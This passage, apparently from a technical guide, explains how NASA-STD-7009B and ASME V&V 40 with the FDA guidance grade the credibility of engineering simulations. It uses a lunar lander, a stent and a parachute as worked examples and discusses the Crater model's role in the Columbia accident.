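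For uncertainty characterisation, the analysts run the model 1,000 times, varying all 40 uncertain inputs and parameters at random within their plausible ranges. The results are:

| | Best estimate | Range | Fails below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | −11 °C | −17 to −5 °C | −20 °C |
| Radio | −27 °C | −32 to −22 °C | −40 °C |

The analysts have carried all known sources of uncertainty through to the results and have numerical ranges for most outputs, so the grade is 3. To earn a 4, they would need a validated method and a statistical analysis of all the outputs.

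This grade depends on how well the analysts know the uncertainty, not on how large it is. A battery temperature range of −40 to +20 °C, calculated in the same way, would also earn a 3, although it would be useless for the decision. Blattnig and colleagues explained that how much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the question, so one scale can't set the limit for every project. The team must report the range next to the grade.

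For results robustness, the analysts have worked out the separate effects of only 7 of the 40 parameters, or 17.5%. That counts as "few", so the grade is 2. The seven do not include the heat path to the radio, though the chamber test suggests it matters.

The panel from the other centre also reviews the analysis, including all the other results factors, and finds the work sound, which earns another 3. The analysts follow a formal, approved procedure but do not measure their compliance with it, so process management scores 2.

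### Thresholds, gaps and the report

A *threshold* is the lowest acceptable level for a factor. NASA only recommended setting thresholds in the 2016 edition, but the 2024 edition made them part of the acceptance criteria that a team must record.

For example, Blattnig and colleagues set thresholds on their scale from 1 to 4 for a calculation of how much radiation would reach astronauts inside a vehicle bound for the Moon or Mars. They required a 3 for both parts of verification and for validation, because most of the flight data came from low Earth orbit, where the radiation is different. They required only a 2 for uncertainty, because the vehicle's design limits were already single numbers. They also required only a 2 for review, process control and the analysts' qualifications, because a website would automate much of the work and catch some errors. A reviewer learns more from a low threshold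 with a stated reason than from a uniform demand for 3.

High thresholds also require more effort. In the hurricane study, the researcher estimated that meeting the level 3 criteria throughout would have added between 1% and 100% to the effort, most likely 25%. Some of the missing steps, such as configuration management, would have taken little effort and been very useful. Others, including formal external review, would have at least doubled the effort on the tasks concerned and added little.

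For the lander, the programme sets a threshold of 3 for most factors and 2 for process management. It sets use assessment at 1 because the first mission cannot score higher on that factor.

| Factor | Threshold | Achieved | Gap | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | | |
| Data pedigree | 3 | 3 | None | |
| Verification | 3 | 3 | None | |
| Validation | 3 | 2 | 1 | Correct the heat path to the radio, then compare with new chamber data |
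| Technical review | 3 | 3 | None | |
| Process management | 2 | 3 | None (1 above) | |
| **Results** | | | | |
| Use assessment | 1 | 1 | None | |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 2 | 1 | Measure the ground temperature at the site more precisely |
| Uncertainty characterisation | 3 | 3 | None | |
| Results robustness | 3 | 2 | 1 | Work out more sensitivities, including some combinations |
| Technical review | 3 | 3 | None | |
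| Process management | 2 | 2 | None | |

The three gaps are the same size in the table, but some would take more work to close than others. The analysts can probably close the robustness gap in a few days, using the 1,000 runs they already have. Closing the ground temperature gap may require another instrument or a different landing site. Closing the validation gap requires another chamber test, because adjusting the model to fit the old radio data would only be calibration.

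The validation gap is also the one that could change the decision. In the chamber, the radio was 9 °C colder than the model predicted. If the same error occurs on the Moon, the best estimate for the radio drops from −27 to −36 °C, and the cold end of its range drops from −32 to −41 °C, below the temperature at which the radio fails. The battery does not have this problem. A decision-maker who saw only that validation was one level short would miss this, so the grades have to be reported with the reasons for them.

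NASA does not prescribe a format for the report but shows two. In a bar chart, each factor has a bar for the level achieved and a mark for the threshold, so a bar that stops below its mark shows a gap. In a spider plot, also called a radar plot, each factor is a spoke, with higher levels further from the centre. One line joins the achieved levels and another joins the thresholds, and there is a gap wherever the first line runs inside the second. The bar chart seems safer because a spider plot can lead readers to judge the model by the area inside the line, which changes with the order of the spokes.

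Besides the grades and gaps, NASA requires the report to include the following:

- an estimate of the uncertainty in numbers or in words, or a clear statement that none exists, with a description of how the team arrived at it
- the findings of any technical reviews
- the qualifications of the people who built and used the model
- the risks of relying on the results, and the reasons for accepting them

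NASA also recommends, but does not require, that the team say whether the results are credible enough for the actual use and include dissenting technical opinions.

The team must add an explicit warning, with at least a rough estimate of the effect on the results, in each of these cases:

- the model missed an acceptance criterion, which includes any threshold
- the use violated an assumption or a limit of the model
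- the software gave warnings or error messages
- the use assessment came out unfavourably, or problems arose in setting up the model
- somebody waived a requirement
- the model has a known defect that nobody has fixed

Where the evidence on one of these points is missing, the team has to warn about that too.

A team that uses a model beyond its permissible uses or outside its domains of verification or validation must also attach a *placard* to the results. This warning label gives the type of limit, how far the team exceeded it and the likely consequences. The lander results need one because the longest chamber test lasted 48 hours and the shadow lasts 60. The team might add that the battery's temperature had almost stopped falling after 40 hours in the chamber, so the extra 12 hours probably matter little.

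This rule goes back to the Columbia accident. The engineer who ran Crater, the impact model used for that flight, had used it only twice before, according to Blattnig and colleagues in their overview of the standard. The foam was about 400 times larger than the model's validated range allowed. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-protection tile was thick. But it had exaggerated the damage in tests with small projectiles, and it ignored the tile's denser lower layer, so engineers concluded that the foam had not gone through. Nobody knew how the model behaved so far outside its validated range. Under the present rules, the results would have to include the figure of 400 and an assessment of what it meant for the prediction.

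### Where the scale came from

When NASA's Chief Engineer asked for a credibility scale, several groups were already working on similar ones. The most influential came from Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) describes this scale, which is for simulations that solve partial differential equations. The Sandia team had tried existing scales, including one for software companies and NASA's scale for the readiness of new technologies, and found it hard to tell what the resulting grades meant.

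The Sandia model has six elements: geometric detail, the quality of the physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification with sensitivity analysis. Each has levels from 0, where the team relies mostly on personal judgement, to 3, where independent outside reviewers have made essentially all of the assessments. Review is part of every element, whereas NASA now grades it separately. Oberkampf and colleagues also graded how faithfully the model represents the physics, which none of NASA's eleven factors does directly. But they rejected the claim that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better, because verification, validation and the handling of uncertainty also matter.

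NASA and Sandia influenced each other. Oberkampf and colleagues thanked 17 NASA employees for their comments, and Blattnig and colleagues thanked the Sandia team for sharing an early version of its work. Blattnig's group, at NASA's Langley Research Center, proposed seven categories because psychologists had found that people can handle only five to nine distinct judgements at once. It chose four levels so that there would be no middle level for assessors to settle on. NASA printed an early version of this scale in the interim standard of 2006, but a team from nine NASA centres wrote a very different one for the final standard of 2008.

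The 2008 scale had eight factors: verification, validation, input pedigree, results uncertainty, results robustness, use history, management and people's qualifications. A paper by Babula and colleagues explained how NASA combined the eight into one overall score. Each of the first five factors had a score for evidence and a score for technical review, with review counting for at most 30%. A 3 for evidence and a 2 for review, with the maximum weight on review, gave a factor score of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. The cap prevented a good review from hiding missing evidence. With a 0 for evidence and a 4 for review, the factor scored only 1.2.

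The overall score was then the lowest of the eight factor scores. Early drafts used a weighted average, but NASA's Engineering Management Board switched to the minimum during the final review, on the principle that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. A model with seven factors at 3 and validation at 1 would have averaged 2.75 with equal weights, but its overall score was 1. The minimum is safer, but it hides large differences between models, since one with a 1 on every factor would get the same score.

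Blattnig and colleagues opposed reducing the scores to a single number, whether the average or the minimum. Oberkampf and colleagues advised against combining scores at all, but they knew from experience that senior managers would ask for a summary, so they suggested always giving the minimum, average and maximum together. Blattnig and colleagues acknowledged in their overview that nobody had used the 2008 standard's scale when it came out, and they recommended that NASA collect data on how well it worked.

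In the 2016 edition, NASA dropped the overall score and the weights, and stated that nobody should do arithmetic with the grades. It also removed the qualifications factor and added data pedigree, so there were still eight factors. The report to the decision-maker still had to cover qualifications.

The 2024 edition split this single assessment in two because, according to NASA, some groups only develop models and others only use them. Technical review is again a separate factor and now appears in both assessments, as does process management. A factor called use assessment replaced model history, which had covered both earlier uses of the model and changes since its last version. Teams no longer grade those changes but consider them when they assess the risks of relying on the results.

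A developer can now release a model with its five capability grades, and each later user adds six grades for a particular analysis. But the developer assigns the capability grades for the original intended use. If another project uses the lander model for a rover at a warm, dusty site near the equator, the model will still have its 3 for data pedigree and 2 for validation, though both grades are based on tests of a different machine in the cold. The rover project has to identify this mismatch in its use assessment and may need to repeat the validation for the rover.

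## Setting and meeting credibility goals with ASME V&V 40 and the FDA guidance

NASA defines what a 3 for validation means, and every team that uses its standard grades against that definition. Under ASME V&V 40, each team writes its own scale for each credibility factor. The team ranks possible activities from least to most rigorous in a list that ASME calls a gradation, then chooses the level that suits the model risk as its *goal*.

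In its webinar, the FDA used the number of samples in a bench test as its example:

- (a) a single sample
- (b) several samples, but too few to be statistically relevant
- (c) a statistically relevant number of samples

If a manufacturer crushes one stent and the force matches the simulation, the match could be luck, because that stent may be stiffer than most. Testing five or six stents shows roughly how much they vary. With a statistically relevant number, the manufacturer can estimate how far the simulated force is from the average stent's and how certain that estimate is. If model risk is medium, the manufacturer would normally choose (b), testing several stents but not a statistically relevant number.

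### The thirteen factors

ASME lists thirteen credibility factors and supplies example ladders, which teams may rewrite. The factors fall into six groups.

| Group | Factor | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Software quality assurance | Whether the developers document, test and track the software |
| | Numerical code verification | Whether the software reproduces known exact solutions |
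| Calculation verification | Discretisation error | How much the result changes with smaller elements or time steps |
| | Numerical solver error | How much the result changes with the settings of the routine that solves the equations |
| | Use error | Whether somebody entered a wrong value or misread an output |
| Model | Model form | How much the choice of equations and simplifications affects the result |
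| | Model inputs | Which inputs matter most, and how uncertain they are |
| Referent | Test samples | How many there are, how much they vary and how well the team measured them |
| | Test conditions | The same for loads, temperatures and other conditions |
| Comparison | Equivalency of input parameters | Whether the simulation and the test had the same inputs |
| | Output comparison | Which outputs the team compares, how rigorously, and how well they agree |
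| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest | Whether the outputs in the validation are the ones the decision depends on |
| | Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use | Whether the tests cover the conditions of the decision |

Four of the factors have several parts, so a full assessment involves 23 ladders. Output comparison, for example, has separate ladders for rigour and for agreement. In draft slides by the ASME subcommittee, the ladder for rigour starts with a comparison by eye, then moves to measuring the differences, then to including the uncertainty of either the model or the test, and finally to including both. If a team overlays the model and test curves and sees no difference, the comparison is near the top for agreement but at the bottom for rigour.

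The subcommittee first tried a scale closer to NASA's. Its April 2012 draft had five numbered levels for nine aspects of a model and its tests, matched to low, moderate and high risk. By February 2014 the subcommittee had switched to descriptions of activities, ordered from low to high credibility.

### From model risk to a goal

V&V 40 gives no exact rule for converting a risk rating into a credibility level, and the two scales often have different lengths. Many teams rate risk in five grades, while most of ASME's credibility scales have three levels and some have two or four. At the FDA webinar, an engineer from the device company Stryker asked what to do when the risk falls between two levels. Pathmanathan said the default is to round up, but the manufacturer may justify any level. He added that the ASME subcommittee was working on a clearer answer.

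Rounding up on a three-level ladder assigns the lowest of five risk grades to level (a), the next two to (b) and the highest two to (c). Medium-high risk therefore calls for the same level as high risk, so a manufacturer whose model has high risk gains little from adding other evidence unless that lowers the rating by two grades.

Finn Donaldson, the FDA review team leader, expected some credibility factors to end up above the model risk and some below it, and said that nobody can match it exactly. His colleague Brent Craven called the choice of goals partly subjective and said that V&V 40 does not assign a number to a model's overall credibility.

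This freedom lets modelers choose goals that suit the available tests. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) assessed a model of the metal strips that surgeons screw across a broken rib. In one context of use, the simulation was the only evidence that longer plates would bend like the existing one, and they rated the risk medium-high. They set their goals at (b) or (c) on three-level scales and at (c) or (d) on four-level scales. But for the number and range of test conditions they chose (a), the lowest level, because they had tested only one condition. They said they had lowered these goals in proportion to the available evidence.

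That reverses the order ASME intended, in which the risk determines the goals and the goals determine the tests. The low goals had some justification, since the question concerned performance in one standard bending test. But if a team sets each goal at the level it has already reached, the final report cannot show a shortfall. A clearer approach would have been to keep the goal that the risk called for, record that the tests fell short, and argue that the shortfall did not matter.

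### The FDA's nine steps

The FDA built its 2023 guidance around V&V 40 and set out the work in nine steps:

1. State the question of interest.
2. Describe the context of use.
3. Rate the model risk.
4. Identify the evidence for the model's credibility and sort it into categories.
5. Choose credibility factors for each piece of evidence, write a ladder for each factor, and set goals.
6. Judge whether the planned evidence would be adequate.
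7. Gather the evidence.
8. Judge whether the evidence is adequate.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility.

After step 6, the manufacturer can send the FDA a *Q-Submission*, a request for feedback before it applies to sell the device. The agency recommends this but does not require it. The submission contains the plan and the argument from step 6 that the tests will be enough.

By then the plan is complete but the manufacturer has not yet paid for the tests, so it can still order more stents if the reviewers think six are too few. If they say so only after the application, the manufacturer may have to repeat all the tests.

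The guidance doesn't specify how much credibility any particular kind of application needs. The FDA decides this case by case, so a Q-Submission is the manufacturer's best chance to find out early. Donaldson expected the guidance to change little for well-established uses of simulation and to matter most for new ones, and he encouraged early contact about those.

### Eight kinds of evidence

Step 4 is the FDA's main addition to V&V 40. The agency defines *credibility evidence* as any evidence that could support a model's credibility and sorts it into eight categories.

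| Category | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code verification results | Tests of the software for bugs | The software calculates the bending of a simple beam correctly |
| 2. Model calibration evidence | How well the model fits the data used to tune it | The simulated force curve matches the one used to set the alloy's stiffness |
| 3. Bench test validation | Comparison with independent laboratory tests | Stents in a crushing machine |
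| 4. In vivo validation | Comparison with data from animals or patients | Blood flow measured in a patient's artery |
| 5. Population-based validation | Comparison of a group of virtual patients with statistics from real ones | The spread of artery sizes in both groups |
| 6. Emergent model behaviour | Known phenomena that appear in the results although nobody built them into the model | A simulated heart pumps harder when it fills more |
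| 7. Model plausibility evidence | Reasons for the choice of equations, assumptions and inputs | The alloy's equations are standard for this metal |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification in the context of use | Checks on the runs that answer the question of interest | The numerical error in the worst-case run |

The category numbers are not a ranking. Pathmanathan described the categories as mainly a communication tool, and a manufacturer may also present evidence that fits none of them.

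The FDA added most of these kinds for models that do not suit the new bench tests V&V 40 assumes. Craven expected the guidance to have the most effect where bench tests are impractical, such as for models that stand in for animal or clinical studies. Bench validation does not always require new tests either. According to *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, the FDA distinguishes tests planned together with the simulation, comparisons with existing measurements, and the reuse of earlier validation results. Tests planned with the simulation are the most relevant because the manufacturer can choose them to fit the question.

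Some categories provide much weaker support than others. Calibration shows only that the model can match the data, which is still useful because some models can't match it with any settings. Population-based validation tests the virtual patients as a group, so errors in individual patients can cancel out.

Emergent behaviour is more convincing than calibration because nobody tuned the model to produce it. The heart example in the table comes from *Simulating cardiac fluid dynamics in the human heart*, a study of a three-dimensional model of the left side of the heart. The link between filling and pumping strength in that example, called the Frank–Starling response, is well known in real hearts. But a modeller can choose which phenomena to report after seeing which ones the model reproduces, which weakens this evidence. Naming the phenomena beforehand in a Q-Submission would help.

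The FDA recommends that manufacturers provide evidence of at least code verification (category 1), the numerical error, and the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour. Evidence of the numerical error can come from categories 3, 4 or 8. Evidence that the model reproduces real behaviour can come from validation (categories 3 to 5) or from "other evidence" (categories 2, 6 and 7). Read literally, this recommendation would allow a model that nobody has ever compared with independent data. The adequacy judgements have to rule out such a model when the decision is serious.

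For bench validation, the FDA recommends V&V 40's credibility factors and gradations of rigor. For other kinds of evidence, the manufacturer may have to define the factors itself. This evidence often comes from newer uses of modelling, for which neither the manufacturer nor the FDA has many earlier cases to compare with.

### Judging adequacy before and after the tests

In step 6, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be enough if the tests turn out as expected. It should also set numerical targets for accuracy at this step. RegDesk, a company that follows medical-device regulation, reports that the FDA recommends doing this in advance. If a team sets its target after seeing a 12% error, it can easily persuade itself that 15% is acceptable.

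In step 8, the manufacturer asks the same question about the results, considering whether the tests covered all the relevant features of the model, whether it met its credibility goals, what limitations remain, and how close the predictions are to a safety threshold. Closeness to the threshold can matter more than the grades. A 10% error is harmless if the predicted strain is half the strain that breaks the metal, but it can reverse the conclusion if the two are within a few per cent of each other.

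A model that misses a credibility goal may still be usable. The manufacturer can explain why the evidence is adequate, ideally by showing that the shortfall could not change the answer to the question of interest. Otherwise, the manufacturer can run more tests, improve the model, or reduce its role in the decision.

In their bone-plate assessment, Park and Lee required each error to be below 5% of the measured value and within the combined uncertainty of the simulation and the test. All five outputs met the first criterion, but two failed the second, and Park and Lee explained one failure well and the other poorly. The well-explained failure was in the force needed to push the plate down by 10 millimetres, where the error was more than twice the uncertainty. By then the titanium has bent permanently, and the model simplifies how it behaves after that point. Park and Lee argued that the properties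 defined in the standard bending test depend on the metal's behaviour up to the point where it starts to yield. Their argument is sound because the force at 10 millimetres was an extra comparison that the standard test does not include.

The other output that failed was bending strength, which is the plate's yield force multiplied by a fixed distance of 8 millimetres. The yield force passed, with an error 0.87 times the uncertainty, but the error in bending strength was 1.18 times the uncertainty. Park and Lee explained that the multiplication makes the error eight times larger but the uncertainty less than eight times larger.

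But multiplying by a fixed number should increase both equally and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio rose because they put the experimental uncertainty of bending strength at 4.5 newton-millimetres, whereas eight times their figure for the yield force (1.54 newtons) would be 12.3 newton-millimetres. With that figure the ratio is 0.86 and the output passes. The output therefore probably failed because of the uncertainty estimate, which a reviewer would discover by repeating the calculation but not by reading the written explanation.

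### A stent from risk rating to report

The following example is hypothetical, and its test results are invented. A manufacturer plans to sell a nickel-titanium stent for leg arteries in widths of 6, 7 and 8 millimetres.

**Steps 1 to 3.** The question, which comes from the FDA, is whether the device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial load it is likely to experience. The manufacturer will simulate all three sizes, then run fatigue tests on real stents of only the size with the highest simulated strain. ASME's (2026) official worked example for V&V 40 similarly uses a model to find the worst-case size of tibial tray for fatigue testing.

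The manufacturer rates influence as medium because the fatigue tests are direct evidence but depend on the model having picked the right size. It rates consequence as medium because a broken strut could narrow the artery again, and the patient might need another procedure. On the pump map described earlier, these ratings give a risk score of 3 out of 5.

**Steps 4 and 5.** The evidence will consist of code verification (category 1), bench validation (category 3) and a check of the numerical error in the worst-case runs (category 8). Here are six of the ladders, with the goals and the levels that the manufacturer later reaches:

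| Factor | Ladder | Goal | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical code verification | (a) none; (b) the vendor's test results; (c) comparison with an exact solution; (d) also a check that the error shrinks at the expected rate | c | c |
| Discretisation error | (a) one mesh; (b) several meshes with stable results; (c) also an estimate of the remaining error | c | c |
| Sensitivity to inputs | (a) not studied; (b) main inputs; (c) all inputs | b | b |
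| Number of test samples | (a) one; (b) several; (c) a statistically relevant number | b | b |
| Rigour of comparison | (a) by eye; (b) differences in numbers; (c) uncertainty of the test or the model included; (d) both included | c | c |
| Agreement | (a) some comparisons within the target; (b) all key comparisons; (c) all comparisons | b | a |

Most goals are near the middle because the risk is medium. The goal for discretisation error is higher because, in *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*, a stent's estimated fatigue safety factor varied by up to a factor of ten depending on numerical choices such as the mesh. A grid of four by four elements across a strut was enough to simulate compression, but fatigue needed a finer one. The same study found that strut thickness and width affected radial force and stress more than the alloy's properties did, so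 the manufacturer starts its sensitivity analysis with those dimensions.

The accuracy target is 10%. According to Park and Lee, V&V 40 associates differences below 10% with medium risk and differences below 5%, including uncertainty, with medium-high risk.

**Step 6.** The manufacturer sends the FDA a Q-Submission arguing that this plan suits the risk. In this example, the reviewers ask the manufacturer to say in advance which comparison matters most. The manufacturer names the one for the size with the highest predicted strain, since that strain determines the answer.

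**Step 7.** It squeezes six stents of each size by the amount expected in the worst case and measures the strain in the most heavily loaded strut.

| Stent width | Predicted peak strain | Average measured strain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 0.50% | 0.52% | 4% |
| 7 mm | 0.55% | 0.57% | 4% |
| 8 mm | 0.60% | 0.68 ± 0.02% | 12% |

Two of the three comparisons meet the target, but the key one, the 8-millimetre stent, does not. Agreement therefore reaches only level (a), one below the goal. If the manufacturer had chosen the key comparison after the test, it could have named the 7-millimetre stent and reported meeting its goal.

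**Step 8.** The 8-millimetre stent also has the highest measured strain, so the model still gave the right size. The remaining risk is fracture, which occurs in this alloy at 0.8% strain. When the manufacturer varies the uncertain inputs, the simulated strain for this stent ranges from 0.55% to 0.65%. The measured strain could be as high as 0.70%, or 1.17 times the prediction. Raising the top of the range by the same factor gives 0.65 × 1.17 ≈ 0.76%, about 5% below the failure strain.

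The manufacturer can therefore argue that the error does not change the answer, and it can cite the fatigue tests on the 8-millimetre stent as further evidence if none of the samples cracks. The argument would fail if the range were slightly wider. For example, the correction would raise a top value of 0.70%, which looks safe by itself, to 0.82%.

A reviewer might still object that nobody knows why the model is wrong for this size. The manufacturer might remeasure the struts and find them thicker than in the design drawings, which would raise the strain for the same squeeze. It could then correct the thickness in the model because the new value comes from a separate measurement, whereas adjusting the thickness until the strains match would only be calibration.

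**Step 9.** The FDA recommends a self-contained report on credibility, separate from the simulation results. It begins with a summary and descriptions of the device, its intended patients and the model. The assessment follows, with the question, the context of use and the risk rating. For each piece of evidence, the manufacturer gives the category, the ladders, the goals, the levels reached, the methods and the results. The report ends with the post-study adequacy judgement, the limitations and the conclusions. In this case, the manufacturer should show the missed goal and the 0.76% calculation and, if it has not found the cause of the error, say so under limitations.

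### What NASA fixes and what ASME leaves open

| | NASA-STD-7009B | V&V 40 and the FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Eleven, which NASA chose | Thirteen in V&V 40; the manufacturer may define others |
| Levels | Five, which NASA defined | Usually two to four, with examples from ASME that the team may rewrite |
| Required level | The team sets a threshold, and criticality informs it | The team sets a goal to match model risk |
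| Minimum level | None | None |
| Outside review | Two of the graded factors | Comes from the FDA's reviewers, outside the grades |

The main advantage of NASA's fixed levels is that a grade means roughly the same thing in every project. A manager who has seen ten assessments knows what a 2 for validation usually involves. The meaning of ASME's letters varies between studies. *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, the heart-pump assessment, used a scale for rigour of comparison that ended at C, while Park and Lee's ended at (d). A C is the best possible grade in the first study and the second best in the other, so readers need to know the scale to interpret the grade.

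A ladder that a manufacturer writes for itself can be more precise than NASA's. NASA's definitions have to cover rockets, radiation and life support, so they use words like "rigorous" and "representative" that two assessors may read differently. A manufacturer that writes "six stents of each size" leaves little to interpret. V&V 40 also splits validation into more parts than NASA, which gives it a single grade, so a reader of a V&V 40 assessment can see whether a weak result comes from too few samples, a poor measurement or a crude comparison.

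The drawback is that the team can make its own test easier by writing an undemanding ladder or lowering the goal. FDA reviewers are a check on this, especially if they see the plan before the tests. A company that uses V&V 40 only for internal design decisions has no outside reviewer unless it appoints one. It would be sensible to keep ASME's example ladders unless the team states a reason to change them. NASA teams can also set low thresholds, but they can't change what a 3 means without openly departing from the standard's scale.

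The schemes also differ in how they treat differences between test conditions and real use. NASA includes them in the validation grade, where a 4 depends on measurements from real operation. Under V&V 40, a stent model can reach the top level for test samples and output comparison even if no one has put the stent in a patient. Only the two applicability factors address whether a crush test represents conditions in an artery well enough.

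## Checking whether the validation evidence covers the decision

A crush test is less informative about a stent in an artery the more the test conditions differ from those in the artery. Even if a model meets every accuracy target in the laboratory, its predictions can still be wrong when the decision involves conditions that nobody tested.

### Validation points and domains

In NASA's standard, a *validation point* is one set of input values at which the model's result agrees with the measurement. The *domain of validation* is the region that encloses these points. Each output can have its own domain of validation, since a model may predict one quantity well everywhere and another only under some conditions. The *domain of operation* encloses all the conditions in which the real system has worked or is meant to work.

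Suppose engineers model a crew capsule's parachute to find the peak force on its lines when it opens. The main inputs are the capsule's speed and the air density. The force depends largely on the dynamic pressure, which is half the density times the speed squared. The engineers run four drop tests and accept errors of up to 10%.

| Test | Speed | Air density | Dynamic pressure | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
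| A | 50 m/s | 1.0 kg/m³ | 1,250 Pa | 2% |
| B | 200 m/s | 0.1 kg/m³ | 2,000 Pa | 4% |
| C | 100 m/s | 0.6 kg/m³ | 3,000 Pa | 6% |
| D | 150 m/s | 0.3 kg/m³ | 3,375 Pa | 7% |

The model passes every test. Managers then use it to judge whether the parachute will hold if the rocket fails soon after lift-off and the capsule has to escape at 180 m/s through air of density 0.9 kg/m³. The speed and the air density each lie within the tested ranges. But the dynamic pressure is 14,580 Pa, more than four times the highest in any test, because no test combined high speed with dense air.

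The emergency can fall inside or outside the domain of validation, depending on how the engineers draw the region. A rectangle covering the full range of each input includes it, while a tight boundary around the four points excludes it. NASA requires only that the region enclose the points, so a reviewer should ask for a plot of the points as well as a list of ranges. Plotting becomes difficult with more inputs. With ten, the equivalent box has 1,024 corners, and a dozen tests would leave nearly all of them empty.

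Even a tight boundary doesn't guarantee agreement everywhere inside it, because agreement between two tested points is inferred. That inference usually holds unless something new happens between the points, such as the fabric starting to tear.

A plot also does not show the effect of conditions the engineers kept constant. The four test parachutes may have been new and freshly packed, while the real one could spend months folded in a capsule. In its 2026 handbook, NASA tells teams to consider emergencies, storage, transport and the transitions between conditions when they choose validation tests.

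For some systems, the tests can cover the whole domain of operation. NASA's example is a model that calculates the shadows the International Space Station casts on its solar arrays and the electric current the arrays produce. The model simplifies the station's shape and largely ignores light reflected from nearby hardware. But its results agreed with video stills and current readings from orbit across the station's domain of operation, so NASA gives it the top grade for validation.

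### What counts as agreement

A point belongs in the domain only if the comparison there is favourable. As the lander's radio showed, a team can meet NASA's minimum, some overlap between the uncertainty ranges, by widening its own range. The rule can also favour the worse of two models. Suppose the measured peak force in one drop test is 40 ± 2 kilonewtons (kN), and two teams predicted it:

| | Prediction | Range | Error | Overlaps 38–42 kN? |
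|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 43.5 ± 1 kN | 42.5–44.5 kN | 3.5 kN | No |
| Model 2 | 52 ± 11 kN | 41–63 kN | 12 kN | Yes |

Model 2 passes with an error of 30%, while Model 1 fails with an error of 9%. Poor measurements also make the test easier to pass. If worse instruments gave a measured force of 40 ± 6 kN, both models would pass.

In the handbook, NASA treats a plot with "significant" overlap as a quick first look and recommends statistical tests such as the t-test. The t-test checks whether the difference between two averages is larger than random scatter would explain. But it has a similar weakness, because it is easy to pass with little data. Suppose the force varies from drop to drop with a standard deviation of 8 kN. After three drops, the usual version of the test detects only errors above about 20 kN, so both models pass. After 30 drops that average 40 kN, it detects errors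 above about 3 kN, and even Model 1 fails.

A stricter criterion requires the team to show that the error is small. Suppose the project allows an error of up to 6 kN. If the uncertainties of the model and the measurement are independent, the engineer can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For Model 1, this gives √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 kN. Its error is between 1.3 and 5.7 kN, so it passes. Model 2 fails because its error could be as large as 23 kN. With the worse instruments, Model 1's error could be as large as 9.6 kN, so it would also fail until somebody measured the force more precisely. NASA's example of a demanding criterion, 99% confidence that the error is below 1%, also sets a limit on the error.

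When the real system varies, comparing averages can miss a bad prediction of the spread. Suppose three measured forces are 38, 40 and 42 kN and a model predicts 30, 40 and 50 kN. The averages match, but the model overpredicts the highest force by 8 kN. The *area metric* includes such differences because it is the area between the cumulative distributions of the predictions and the measurements. With equal numbers of predictions and measurements, it equals the average absolute difference between corresponding values in the two sorted lists, here (8 + 0 + 8) / 3, or about 5.3 kN. The result is in kN, so the team can compare it directly with a limit.

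All these measures need a measurement to compare with. At 14,580 Pa the parachute engineers have none, and a better metric cannot help them.

### Crater and the foam that hit Columbia

The engineers who assessed the foam strike on Columbia in January 2003 were in the same position. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report explains how they used Crater, the impact model described earlier, and what happened to the model's results.

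Crater began in 1966 as an equation for the damage that tiny meteoroids would do to Apollo spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted it to the heat-protection tiles on the shuttle's underside. They normally used it to judge whether ice falling from the fuel tank would threaten the shuttle during launch. It gives the depth *p* to which a projectile penetrates:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

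L, d and ρ are the projectile's length, diameter and density, V is its speed at right angles to the tile, and V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments.

Engineers compared Crater with tests from 1978, 1979 and 1999, in which small pieces of ice and foam hit single tiles. They never tested large pieces because they believed pieces that large could not hit the shuttle.

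| | Crater's tested or permitted range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 16 to 48 kg/m³ | 38 kg/m³ |
| Speed | up to about 250 m/s | about 210 m/s |
| Diameter | 1 to 5 cm | 15 cm |
| Volume | up to 50 cm³ | about 20,000 cm³ |

The foam's shape, density and speed were all within the limits, but its diameter was three times the maximum and its volume 400 times the maximum. For a fixed shape, density and speed, Crater's predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, so the prediction rises about sixfold from the largest test block (3 × 1 × 1 inches) to Columbia's foam (20 × 10 × 6 inches). No test had shown whether the real damage grows at that rate.

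The engineer who ran Crater was formally trained to use it but had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced analysts in California. At the time, the team thought the foam was even larger, 640 times the tested volume.

The team discounted Crater's alarming prediction partly because the model had exaggerated the damage in earlier tests. But those tests all used small projectiles, so the team could not tell from them whether Crater would also exaggerate the damage from a large piece of foam. The team also argued that Crater ignored the tile's denser bottom layer. This was sound physics, but it did not establish how much that layer would slow a large piece of foam.

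The front edge of the wing is made of carbon panels instead of tiles. For these the team used a similar equation, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's 15 scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam, being less dense than ice, would not break through at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the panels further. As with the first equation, the team used its judgement to set aside an alarming result.

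The foam had hit a panel. In July 2003, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a similar panel at 237 metres a second, and it made a hole 40 centimetres across, according to FlightGlobal journalist Warwick. The damage surprised the testers because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel.

During the flight, the team wanted photographs of the wing, which would have replaced much of the extrapolation with observation. Engineers and other staff asked for them three times, but the shuttle's managers did not pursue the requests.

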